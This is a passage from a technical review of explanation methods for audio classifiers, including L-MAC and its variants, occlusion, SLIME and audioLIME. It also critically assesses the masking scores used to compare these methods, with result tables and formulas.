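Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a CNN14 classifier pretrained on a different large sound collection. They then trained the classifier on three of ESC-50's five folds, with background noise added from the WHAM! dataset. It correctly classified 78 per cent of the clips in one of the remaining folds and 75 per cent in the other. They trained the decoder on the same folds with the same kind of noise.

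They then scored the explanations on the two unused folds in two tests. The in-domain test added WHAM! noise again, while the out-of-domain test mixed pairs of clips, producing combinations that were not in the decoder's training data. The scores below are for masks on the ordinary spectrogram.

| | In-domain: average increase | In-domain: average drop | Mixtures: average increase | Mixtures: average drop |
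|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 36.25 | 1.15 | 60.63 | 4.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 10.11 | 14.12 | 17.62 |
| L2I | 1.63 | 12.78 | 5.00 | 25.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 15.45 | 0.37 | 31.15 |

L-MAC did far better than every other method on both scores. Grad-CAM came second on the mixtures and was well ahead of the other gradient methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. L2I did poorly, but Paissan and colleagues had adapted it to a classifier its designers had not used. L-MAC scored only very slightly worse when it masked the ordinary spectrogram than when it masked the mel spectrogram, where its average increase on the mixtures was 60.25.

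L-MAC also marked less of the recording. When Paissan and colleagues added speech to the clips, its masks had an average value of 0.05, against 0.22 for Grad-CAM, yet its average increase was 70.75, against 20.37. Its higher scores therefore didn't come from keeping more sound, but its decoder had trained on almost the same quantities that the scores measure, and none of the gradient methods had.

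Some of the numbers look wrong. Grad-CAM's input fidelity on the mixtures is 0.00, which means the classifier's prediction changed every time the input was masked. This is hard to reconcile with an average drop of 17.62 per cent, or with the same method's score of 0.69 with mel masks.

The in-domain scores may all be about half their correct size. Paissan and colleagues also report the complexity of each map, which measures how evenly its values are spread and doesn't depend on the classifier's response to the mask. For plain gradient maps, complexity was 5.48 in-domain and 11.06 on mixtures, and it also about doubles for nearly every other method. Changing the background is unlikely to double the complexity of so many kinds of map, but dividing the in-domain totals by twice the number of clips would produce this pattern. It would also explain how L-MAC's explanations could lose the predicted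 class on 58 per cent of in-domain clips while confidence dropped by only about 1 per cent. Such an error wouldn't change the ranking of methods, but it matters when other papers reuse the numbers.

L-MAC's lead was smaller on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds. With speech added, Grad-CAM had a lower average drop than L-MAC (7.16 against 9.91) and preserved the predicted class more often (91 per cent of clips against 86). Grad-CAM's masks were more than twice as large, with an average value of 0.61 against 0.26. With white noise added, Grad-CAM also had a higher average increase (37.37 against 31.62).

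### Working on the waveform

Reusing the original phases causes audible artefacts because those phases describe the whole mixture. If a bark and an engine overlap at 500 Hz, the phase there depends on both sounds and stays the same after the mask removes most of the engine. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working on the waveform with parts of SepFormer, a network designed to separate overlapping voices.

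SepFormer's encoder turns the waveform into a grid $H_e$ with learned filters in place of the STFT. A decoder like L-MAC's turns the classifier's four deepest layers into a second grid, $H_d$, of the same shape. A mask network receives a blend of the two:

$$M = \text{MaskNet}\big(\alpha H_d + (1-\alpha) H_e\big)$$

LMAC-TD multiplies $H_e$ by this mask, and SepFormer's decoder turns the result directly into sound. The mask network receives only information from the classifier's layers at α = 1 and only the encoded recording at α = 0.

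The loss is structured like L-MAC's, except that its size term sums the magnitudes in the explanation's spectrogram. Keeping a loud sound therefore adds more to the loss than keeping a quiet one, whereas L-MAC penalizes every cell equally. Mancini and colleagues weighted the term for the kept part 25 times as heavily as the term for the removed part, and chose the settings partly by listening to the results.

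| Mixtures of two ESC-50 clips (2024) | L-MAC | LMAC-TD, α = 0.75 | LMAC-TD, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase (higher is better) | 60.63 | 59.50 | 39.88 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 4.82 | 3.42 | 7.60 |
| Average gain (higher is better) | 35.85 | 21.22 | 9.30 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Input fidelity (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

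On the mixtures, LMAC-TD with α = 0.75 was about as good as L-MAC overall, and 19 listeners preferred its explanations. The paper reports a much larger advantage in-domain, with an average increase of 69.75 for LMAC-TD against 36.25 for L-MAC. But the L-MAC figure may be half its correct size, while LMAC-TD's complexity scores show no sign of halving. Doubling L-MAC's figure gives 72.5, which would remove LMAC-TD's advantage.

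Nearly all of these results come from the teams that designed the methods. An independent comparison by Madabushi and colleagues in 2026 gives a less clear ranking. They added high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds in a set of poultry recordings, then tested LMAC-TD, L2I and two methods that remove parts of the input, CoughLIME and AudioLIME.

| Poultry recordings with added noise (2026) | LMAC-TD | L2I | CoughLIME | AudioLIME |
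|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase (higher is better) | 34.1 | 30.2 | 49.9 | 27.7 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 5.4 | 7.7 | 44.6 | 3.3 |
| Confidence lost when the explanation is removed (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Confidence with only the explanation (higher is better) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

LMAC-TD beat L2I on three of these four measures, but AudioLIME beat LMAC-TD on three. The results for LMAC-TD also can't all describe one classifier. If removing the explanation lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.91, its confidence must have been at least 0.91 to begin with. Its confidence on the explanation alone was only 0.07, so the average drop would have been at least 84 per cent, far above the reported 5.4. Madabushi and colleagues used a committee of other classifiers for part of their evaluation, which may explain the mismatch. They did not test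 Grad-CAM or the original L-MAC, so the study can't confirm L-MAC's main result.

### Explaining a match between sound and text

Some newer classifiers have no fixed set of classes. CLAP, a widely used example, has one network that turns a recording into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a phrase. Its training makes the two lists similar when the phrase describes the recording. To classify a clip, a user writes phrases such as "this is the sound of a cat", and CLAP picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the clip's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLAP needs no training examples for the chosen classes.

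L-MAC's loss doesn't fit such a classifier because it needs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, therefore give the decoder the phrase as well as the feature maps, and train it to preserve similarity. If $t_i$ is the list of numbers for phrase *i* and $a_j$ is the one for recording *j*, the main part of the loss of their method, LMAC-ZS, is

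$$\sum_{i,j} \left| \, t_i^{\top} a_j - t_i^{\top} a_j^{\text{masked}} \right| + \lambda_1 \lVert M_{ij} \rVert_1$$

Here $a_j^{\text{masked}}$ comes from the recording after masking, and the mask $M_{ij}$ depends on both the phrase and the recording. Another term makes the explanations for two phrases about as similar as the phrases themselves, so "dog" and "rain" should pick out different parts of the same recording.

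L-MAC's loss rewards a mask for raising the classifier's confidence as far as possible, while LMAC-ZS's loss penalises a mask that raises the similarity above its original value. That seems a better aim for an explanation, since the sound a classifier used shouldn't score higher than the original recording did. But Paissan and colleagues still evaluated LMAC-ZS by average increase, which rewards masks that raise the score.

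The decoder learned from the same collections as CLAP, without using the ESC-50 class labels. Training took two passes through the data, or about eight hours on one graphics card. The comparison with several gradient methods used ESC-50, where CLAP correctly classified 78.9 per cent of the clean clips and 64 per cent of those with added speech.

| Masks on the ordinary spectrogram (2024) | LMAC-ZS | Grad-CAM++ |
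|---|---|---|
| Clean clips: average increase | 43.35 | 32.50 |
| Clean clips: average drop | 4.29 | 8.97 |
| Clean clips: average mask value | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Speech added: average increase | 25.73 | 34.13 |
| Speech added: average drop | 15.90 | 12.24 |
| Speech added: average mask value | 0.05 | 0.34 |

On clean clips, LMAC-ZS did better than Grad-CAM++ and used much smaller masks. When speech was added, Grad-CAM++ did better, but its masks were about seven times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which method chose the sound more accurately.

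The faithfulness score did not distinguish the methods on clean clips. LMAC-ZS and SmoothGrad both scored 0.78, even though SmoothGrad, a gradient method, produced masks with an average value of only 0.0001. Removing so little sound should barely change CLAP's output, so the removal procedure itself may have disrupted the model.

LMAC-ZS can also return an almost empty mask. For a recording of a cat, the phrase "glass breaking" produced a blank mask, while the Grad-CAM++ map stayed the same as for "cat". Across many clips, LMAC-ZS's masks were small whenever the similarity between the clip and the phrase was low. A nearly empty mask is useful to someone who asks about a sound that isn't in the recording. However, if the researchers rescaled the Grad-CAM++ maps in the usual way, those maps could not have become faint.

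### Does the mask show what the classifier used?

A decoder learns to produce sound that the classifier responds to strongly, but that sound may not be what made the classifier choose the class on the original recording. For example, white noise has energy at every time and frequency, so a mask can shape it into almost any pattern, including the harmonics of a bark that isn't in the recording. The classifier could then label the masked sound "dog" with high confidence, although it had responded to something else in the full clip.

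L-MAC's results leave this possibility open. When Paissan and colleagues added white noise to the ESC-50 clips, the classifier labelled only 38.6 per cent of them correctly, but L-MAC's explanations raised its confidence in the predicted class on 83.62 per cent. So on at least 45 per cent of the clips, the explanation raised confidence in a wrong class. The mask may have found the sounds that misled the classifier, which would be valuable, or it may have made a convincing example of the wrong class from the noise, and average increase would be the same in both cases.

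LMAC-TD gives another reason for doubt. At α = 0, its mask network receives nothing from the classifier's layers for the clip it is explaining, not even the predicted class. It still preserved that class on 82 per cent of the mixtures and tied for the highest faithfulness score. Each mixture contained one sound 5 decibels louder than the other, so a network that had learned to extract the louder sound would probably have done well without any information about the classifier's decision on that clip.

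This result is not conclusive. The classifier's output depends only on the recording, so a powerful enough mask network could learn from the recording alone what the classifier would use. The classifier also shaped the mask network during training, through the loss. And access to the classifier's layers did help, since average increase rose from 39.88 at α = 0 to 59.50 at α = 0.75. But the result does mean that a decoder can score well without tracing how the classifier reached its decision.

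Supporters of decoders can reply that one network has to serve thousands of recordings, so it is harder for the network to learn a special trick for each one. Paissan and colleagues say that masks from a decoder were more faithful and easier to understand than the alternative, but give no figures. They also found that L-MAC's masks changed when they randomised the classifier's weights, so the decoder depends on the classifier's features.

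Shoda and colleagues object that L2I and L-MAC don't guarantee that the classifier will repeat its prediction when given the explanation audio as input. Input fidelity measures how often it does. On the ESC-50 mixtures, the classifier assigned 19 per cent of L-MAC's explanations to a different class from the one it had predicted for the original mixture.

Their own system, AnomSep, removes this gap by calculating its decision from the sound it plays. It monitors a place for unusual sounds, such as those of a break-in. AnomSep reconstructs as much of the input as it can from a dictionary learned from normal recordings, and a neural network refines what is left over. The anomaly score is the average squared amplitude of the resulting waveform, so a guard who plays it hears exactly what produced the score, including any normal speech that leaked in and caused a false alarm.

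This guarantee covers only the step from the separated sound to the score. The guard can't tell by listening why the neural network left a particular sound in the waveform, and the sounds it leaves in largely determine the decision. AnomSep also explains only its own detections, not the decisions of a classifier already in use.

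## Removing parts of the sound and measuring the change

Another way to explain a classifier already in use is to remove part of the recording, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. This doesn't require gradients, a second network or access to the classifier's weights. Researchers who favour this method define importance causally, so a sound is important if the output would have been different without it. A gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change to the input, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as deleting a bird's call.

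In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert (2020) found that 26 explanation methods work by removing parts of the input and measuring the change. They differ in how they remove the parts, which output they record, and how they turn the changes into a score for each part.

### Occlusion on a spectrogram

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It covers one patch *P* of the spectrogram *X* with some filler, giving an altered spectrogram $X_{-P}$, and records how far the class score falls:

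$$O_c(P) = S_c(X) - S_c(X_{-P})$$

The software then moves the patch and repeats the measurement until it has covered the whole spectrogram. The heatmap is positive where the sound supported the class and negative where it counted against it.

In the bittern example, removing the boom lowers the score from −2 to −6, so occlusion gives the boom a value of 4. Removing the insect raises the score from −2 to 4, so the insect gets −6. These values match HiResCAM's.

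The result depends on the size of the patch. A patch much smaller than a call leaves most of the call in place, and the classifier may still recognise it. A large patch can remove several sounds at once. *How phonemes contribute to deep speaker models?* (2024) describes a patch that moves one frame at a time. The patch is seven frames long, to match the stretch of input that reaches one unit in the last layer of a speaker-recognition network. Other researchers choose units that mean something to a listener. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023), for example, uses whole words.

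Small patches also take a lot of computation. A ten-second clip for CNN14 has 1,001 frames. If we ignore the last frame and use patches of 20 frames by 8 mel bands (200 milliseconds by an eighth of the mel axis), patches laid side by side need 50 × 8 = 400 forward passes, plus one for the unaltered clip. The 400 rises to 1,485 if neighbouring patches overlap by half in both directions, and to 55,917 if the patch moves one cell at a time.

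If only the frequencies matter, each band can be removed from the whole recording, one at a time, which takes eight passes here. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) applies this shortcut to language models that answer questions about audio. It measures how much the probability of each piece of the answer falls when a band is missing, and uses a separate calculation to find which moments mattered.

### What fills the hole

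A classifier expects a complete spectrogram, so something must replace the missing sound. Kelly and Chockler (2026) argue in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* that audio has a natural neutral value, because one can delete a frequency, whereas a covered pixel in a photograph still needs a colour.

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested how three classifiers respond to deleted sound by replacing the entire spectrogram of each of 1,100 clips with filler. The classifiers were a transformer called AST and two versions of a network from the PANNs family, which includes CNN14. One of the PANNs versions had been trained on spectrograms with random strips blanked out. The table gives each classifier's leading class and its average confidence in that class.

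| Filler | AST | PANNs, ordinary training | PANNs, trained with blanked strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
| Average level of each frequency | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Random noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

None of the fillers was neutral. Covering a patch with zeros removes a sound but can also add evidence for "Silence" or "Music". Occlusion attributes the combined effect to the missing sound. The altered clip may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is a problem for the masking scores too.

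*Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) reports that many short gaps reduce classifier performance more than fewer long gaps with the same total length. Part of the drop therefore comes from how the gaps break up the sound, which is a particular concern for methods that remove many small pieces at once.

### SLIME fits a simple model to many removals

SoundLIME, or SLIME, removes several parts at a time. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon introduced it in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (2017) by adapting LIME, a general explanation method, to sound. SLIME cuts a recording into time segments, frequency bands, or time-frequency blocks. It then removes random combinations of these parts and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which parts remain.

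Let $z_i$ be 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The linear model predicts

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

and SLIME chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_z \rho(z)\,\big[C(z) - g(z)\big]^2$$

where *C*(*z*) is the classifier's output for that combination. The factor $\rho(z)$ gives more influence to combinations that resemble the full recording. SLIME also limits how many parts the model can use. A large positive weight means that the part tended to raise the output, whatever else was present.

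Mishra, Sturm and Dixon used SLIME to explain a network that detects singing. They cut a 1.6-second excerpt into six stretches of time and four frequency bands. This gave 24 blocks, and about 16.8 million combinations of blocks kept or removed, of which they tested 2,000. The excerpt contained singing for its first 0.9 seconds, and the three blocks with the highest weights all contained singing. The blocks that counted most against singing all came after the first second. Testing 10,000 combinations took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop, and the time grew in proportion to the number of combinations.

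They also used SLIME to examine a decision tree that detected singing with 71.4 per cent accuracy. They chose two excerpts in which people sang in only four of the ten segments. In each excerpt, only one of the three segments that most influenced the tree contained singing, which is about what random picking would give. For a random forest, another kind of classifier, two of the top three segments contained singing in one excerpt and all three did in the other. Two excerpts are too few to judge either system, but the results gave the researchers a specific reason to distrust the tree.

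In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) then tested how much SLIME's explanations depend on the filler. They explained each of eight excerpts with five different fillers, each time listing the three most influential of the excerpt's ten parts. For seven of the eight excerpts, no part appeared on all five lists. For one excerpt that the network confidently labelled as singing, the list was parts 1, 3 and 4 when the filler was zeros, and parts 5, 7 and 8 when it was the excerpt's average level.

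To choose between fillers, they made excerpts with singing in exactly three of ten segments and kept the 656 that the network correctly labelled as singing. They then counted how many of the sung segments SLIME found with each filler.

| Filler | Found all three | Found at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Average level of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest level in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
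| Three segments picked at random | 0.8% | 18% |

SLIME did far better than chance with every filler, and best when the filler was the excerpt's average. But the test assumes that the network used all the singing equally. This network predicts only whether someone is singing in the central frame, with the rest of the excerpt as context, so singing at the edges may have mattered little. A faithful explanation could therefore leave out a segment that contains singing.

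SLIME's explanations also vary from run to run because it picks the combinations at random. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations with ten segments became stable only at 50,000 or more samples. But ten segments have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 50,000 samples test each one about 49 times on average. With a fixed filler, testing every combination once would remove the randomness and take about a fiftieth as many tests.

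### audioLIME removes whole instruments

Rectangular blocks suit sound poorly because one block can contain several sounds and one note can spread across many blocks. *audioLIME* (2020) therefore uses source separation, software that splits a recording into tracks such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. It removes different combinations of tracks, mixes the rest, and fits a linear model as SLIME does. The altered recordings still sound like music, and a user can listen to the track with the highest weight.

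The number of removals is also small. In Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer's *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), recordings had four to six tracks, so audioLIME could try every combination of tracks, 16 to 64 per recording. An earlier method that cut spectrograms into about 300 irregular regions needed 50,000 samples per explanation.

To test audioLIME, Haunschmid and colleagues trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano on mixes where drums always accompanied the guitar. The simpler version of the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time on similar mixes but only 12.6 per cent when drums accompanied the piano instead. When the networks labelled a mix of piano and drums "guitar", audioLIME identified the drums as the main reason more than 99 per cent of the time. It did so whether the tracks were perfectly separated or estimated by software.

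This test suited audioLIME because the misleading sound was one of its tracks. If a poultry classifier relies on fan noise and the separator has no track for fans, the separator will put the hum into one or more of the tracks it does have. Haunschmid and colleagues also did not divide the tracks into time segments, so their explanations show that the drums mattered but not which beats did.

### The 2026 study of machine sounds

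If removing parts of a sound shows what a classifier uses, it can also test other explanations of that classifier. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, January 2026) uses this test to evaluate four explanation methods on a detector of abnormal machine sounds.

The recordings came from DCASE 2023 Task 2, a public benchmark with 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes, valves and toy trains. Each type has 1,000 normal recordings for training and 200 test recordings, some of them abnormal. The detector is a convolutional network that turns a recording into a list of numbers. Its anomaly score depends on how far that list is from the lists for normal recordings.

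Buck and colleagues divided the spectrogram, which reaches 8,000 Hz, into five bands of 1,600 Hz. For each test recording and each explanation method, they computed the average value of the heatmap in every band. They then set one band at a time to zero and recorded the size of the change in the detector's output:

$$\Delta_b = \big|\,\text{output on the full recording} - \text{output without band } b\,\big|$$

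A faithful method should give high values to the bands whose removal changes the output most. To measure this, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item *i*, and there are *n* items, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For example, suppose a heatmap ranks five bands correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. The squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

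| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 (ToyDrone) | 0.976 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 (ToyTrain) | 0.922 (ToyCar) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Buck and colleagues conclude that occlusion is the most faithful of the four methods and advise caution with Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. They describe occlusion as the best method on nearly all the machines, but in their results it had the highest correlation on nine of the 14.

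### How far to trust the ranking

Buck and colleagues concede that occlusion is "naturally advantaged in this setting". Occlusion and the test used to judge it both measure how the output changes when part of the sound is removed, though occlusion removes small patches and the test removes large bands. If a detector responds strongly to the filler, both measurements will wrongly include that response in the importance of the missing sound. The correlation of 0.884 therefore mostly shows that removing small parts and removing large parts give similar results.

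This measure also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. It ignores the direction of the change, so a band that lowered the anomaly score counts as much as one that raised it by the same amount. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its map can be blank over a band that strongly lowered the score. Some of its poor correlations may come from this mismatch.

With only five bands, the ranking is coarse, and for a single recording only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Because of the averaging over time, a heatmap could also mark entirely the wrong moments and still get a perfect score. Some of Buck and colleagues' wording suggests that they ranked the five bands within each recording, and some suggests that they ranked the recordings for each band.

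Their printed p-values don't help, because they can't all be correct if every machine had 200 test recordings and the same significance test. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance, so with equal numbers of recordings, a stronger correlation should have a smaller p-value. Yet for Grad-CAM, the correlation of 0.781 on the slider has a p-value of 0.186, while the correlation of 0.209 on the valve has a p-value of 0.002. For SmoothGrad, a correlation of 0.751 has a p-value of 0.542, while a correlation of 0.090 has a p-value that rounds to zero.

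It's also unclear whether they retrained the detector. Their outline of the framework says they retrain it after removing each band, but their definition of the change in output only involves blanking out the band in a test recording. They clearly did retrain in one experiment, where removing the lowest band cut the average AUC from 73.5 to 63.0 per cent on one set of machines and from 72.0 to 67.5 per cent on the other. A retrained detector can learn to use the remaining bands, so its output doesn't show what the original relied on. They probably kept the original detector for the correlations, since occlusion's agreement above 0.96 on four machines would be surprising otherwise.

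Grad-CAM's small lead over integrated gradients means little. Each method did better on seven of the 14 machines, and the ranking depends on how the correlations are averaged. Buck and colleagues used Fisher's transformation, which gives extra weight to correlations near 1. With plain averages, integrated gradients leads, at 0.49 to Grad-CAM's 0.44.

Grad-CAM was still unreliable on this detector. On three of the 14 machines, its ranking of the bands was negatively correlated with the measured effect of removing them, and on two more the correlation was below 0.25. This finding doesn't depend on occlusion's advantage, although the treatment of negative values may explain part of it. Grad-CAM agreed closely with the measurements on other machines, but an engineer couldn't tell from one heatmap which case applied. Removing the five bands one at a time would measure their effects on that recording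 directly, using five forward passes.

### When either of two sounds is enough

Removing one part at a time fails when a recording contains more evidence than the classifier needs. In the earlier example of two identical calls, removing either call leaves the other, so the score stays at its cap of 5 and occlusion's map is as blank as HiResCAM's.

Such redundancy is common in sound. Birds repeat their calls, for example, and the harmonics of a note are spread over many frequencies. The machine study can't detect the errors this redundancy causes. If a worn bearing makes noise in two bands and the classifier needs only one of them to recognize the fault, removing either band alone barely changes the output. Occlusion and the study's measure of faithfulness would then both rate the two bands as unimportant, and their agreement would count as evidence of faithfulness.

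Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Explanations Explain?* that when two features each produce the same output alone as they do together, an explanation should credit both equally. To test this for images, they generate two patches with this property and check whether a method divides the credit between them.

SLIME's linear model can do this because some of its samples lack both sounds. Suppose its samples are the four combinations of two calls being present or absent, weighted equally. The table compares three made-up classifiers that all give a score of 5 when both calls are present and 0 when neither is.

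| How the classifier works | Occlusion, each call | Linear model, each call | Smallest set that keeps the score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either call is enough | 0 | 2.5 | one call, either one |
| It needs both calls | 5 | 2.5 | both calls |
| Each call adds 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | both calls |

The linear model always gives each call some credit, but it can't distinguish the three classifiers. The result is also weaker because SLIME gives more influence to samples close to the full recording. If the sample without either call had almost no influence on the fit, both weights in the top row would fall towards zero.

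Occlusion distinguishes the three cases if the user knows to remove both calls together. Without that knowledge, the search takes a lot of computation, because the 400 patches in CNN14's ten-second clip form 79,800 pairs.

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of sounds that is enough by itself to produce the original class. Kelly and Chockler's tool FreqReX does this for frequencies. It splits them into groups, runs the classifier on different combinations of groups, and divides the groups that matter into smaller ones. It then adds frequencies in order of estimated importance until the classifier returns the original class, which gives a "sufficient" set. FreqReX also looks for a "necessary" set, which must produce the class by itself and change the class when removed. If either of two calls at different pitches is enough, the sufficient set contains one call and the necessary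 set contains both.

*The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) points out that a prediction can have several sufficient sets and that many programs return just one. This can mislead users, because a call missing from that set may also have been enough by itself. Finding the smallest set is also impractical, and *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) describes its sets as only approximately minimal.

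To test whether FreqReX finds frequencies that matter, Kelly and Chockler altered the ones it ranked highest. In music and emotion classifiers, changing a single frequency out of about 240,000 changed the predicted class 58 per cent of the time. The classifiers are therefore sensitive to those frequencies, but altering a frequency's strength or phase can add evidence for another class as well as remove evidence for the original one.

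FreqReX also treats each frequency as one unit for the whole clip. If a bird gives the same call twice, the two calls contain the same frequencies, so FreqReX keeps or removes both calls together. It could show that the pitch mattered, but not that one call would have been enough.

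## Whether masking scores measure faithfulness

Researchers also remove sound to compare explanation methods, and most claims that one method is more faithful than another are based on the resulting masking scores. These scores don't require anyone to label the important sound, need only one or two extra runs of the classifier per clip, and work for heatmaps, decoders and occlusion. They also test an explanation against the classifier rather than against a person's expectations. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tumour detector whose positive training scans all have a small cross at the bottom. Covering the cross would change the detector's output, so a map that marks the cross would rightly get a good masking score, even though most people would reject the map.

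### Scoring a decoder on what it learned to do

L-MAC had an advantage over Grad-CAM in Paissan and colleagues' comparison, because its decoder had trained on nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. The scores are still informative, because the decoder had not seen the test clips and the classifier stayed fixed. On ESC-50 clips with added white noise, the classifier gave 86 per cent of L-MAC's explanations the same class as the full clip. The decoder had therefore learned to find sound that this classifier assigns to the predicted class.

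The masking scores don't show that L-MAC traces the classifier's original decision better than Grad-CAM does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned Opti-CAM for a low average drop on photographs, but it did worse than Grad-CAM in their dead-zone test.

A fairer comparison would use a measure that none of the methods were trained on. Paissan and colleagues ran one such test, remove-and-retrain. They deleted the cells that L-MAC ranked highest, trained a new classifier on what was left, and found that accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random cells. L-MAC therefore marked sound that carries information about the class. But they compared L-MAC only with random deletion, and the new classifier may use different evidence from the original.

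### A mask that keeps everything

Keeping the whole recording is the easiest way to get a perfect average drop. The classifier's output doesn't change, so the average drop is 0 and input fidelity is 1. The faithfulness score is also high because the removed part is empty. Paissan and colleagues included this baseline in their white-noise test.

| ESC-50 with white noise | L-MAC | Grad-CAM | Keep everything |
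|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase (higher is better) | 83.62 | 8.87 | 0 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 1.50 | 20.88 | 0 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Input fidelity (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Average mask value | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1 |

The useless mask gets the best result on three of the four scores, so the scores are weak evidence of faithfulness unless a paper also reports the size of its masks. Here the mask sizes support L-MAC, which scored better than Grad-CAM with an average mask value one third as large.

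A tiny change to the useless mask is enough to give it a high average increase. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative method that keeps every pixel of a photograph except the one in the top left corner. Deleting that pixel raises the network's confidence almost as often as it lowers it, and average increase counts every rise, however small. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average increase of 45.5 per cent and an average drop of 0.15 per cent, compared with 5.9 and 66.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks in the study and the best average increase on four.

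Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score that also penalises large masks:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency measures how closely the map resembles a new map made from the masked image. Complexity here is the mask's average value. The three quantities that ADCC combines all range from 0 to 1. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0.

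Domeniconi and colleagues then showed that a nearly uniform mask can score well on ADCC too. Their mask has the value 0.5 everywhere except for two pixels, so it only dims the picture. If the network's confidence doesn't change, the average drop is 0, the complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1. ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about what Poppi and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16. The same mask should work on many audio classifiers, because halving every value in a magnitude spectrogram only makes the recording 6 decibels quieter.

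To test which scores are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks to recognise geometric shapes on busy, unrelated backgrounds. They ran ten explanation methods and measured how closely each map matched the shape's outline. Of all the scores they compared, average drop correlated most weakly with this match. It also came last on a second synthetic dataset, FunnyBirds. The first test assumes that the networks used the whole shape, although a corner may be enough to recognise a triangle. Even so, the results count against average drop, which many papers rely on.

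### Soft masks change the volume

Most heatmaps contain many values between 0 and 1. When researchers use such a heatmap as a mask, those values make parts of the sound quieter without removing them.

| Heatmap value on a sound | Level in the kept part | Level in the removed part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | silent |
| 0.5 | 6 dB quieter | 6 dB quieter |
| 0.1 | 20 dB quieter | 0.9 dB quieter |
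| 0.02 | 34 dB quieter | 0.2 dB quieter |

Suppose a heatmap ranks every cell correctly but gives one cell a value 50 times that of the other important cells. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 gives those other cells a value of 0.02. The kept part of the sound is then nearly silent and the removed part is nearly complete, so the map scores badly on both. Taking the square root of every value would raise 0.02 to 0.14 and could improve the scores a lot without changing the ranking.

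Low mask values probably explain some of the very low scores for gradient methods. In the white-noise test, the masks from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had an average value of only 0.01, and the methods scored 0 and 0.75 per cent on average increase. They may have marked the wrong sound, or the right sound too faintly. L-MAC avoids this problem because its decoder learns mask values that work at the right volume.

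The average mask value doesn't resolve the question either. Grad-CAM's 0.18 could come from keeping 18 per cent of the cells at full volume or from making every cell about 15 decibels quieter. A better comparison would keep the same share of top-ranked cells at full volume for every method.

Some scores do use only the ranking. Eshghi and colleagues list deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, and insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred image and adds them back. Remove and Debias (ROAD) compares two orders of removal. Let $p_{\text{most}}(q)$ be the classifier's confidence after losing the share *q* of pixels that the map ranks highest, and $p_{\text{least}}(q)$ its confidence after losing the same share from the bottom of the ranking. As Domeniconi and colleagues computed it, the score is

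$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{q} \big( p_{\text{least}}(q) - p_{\text{most}}(q) \big), \qquad q = 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8$$

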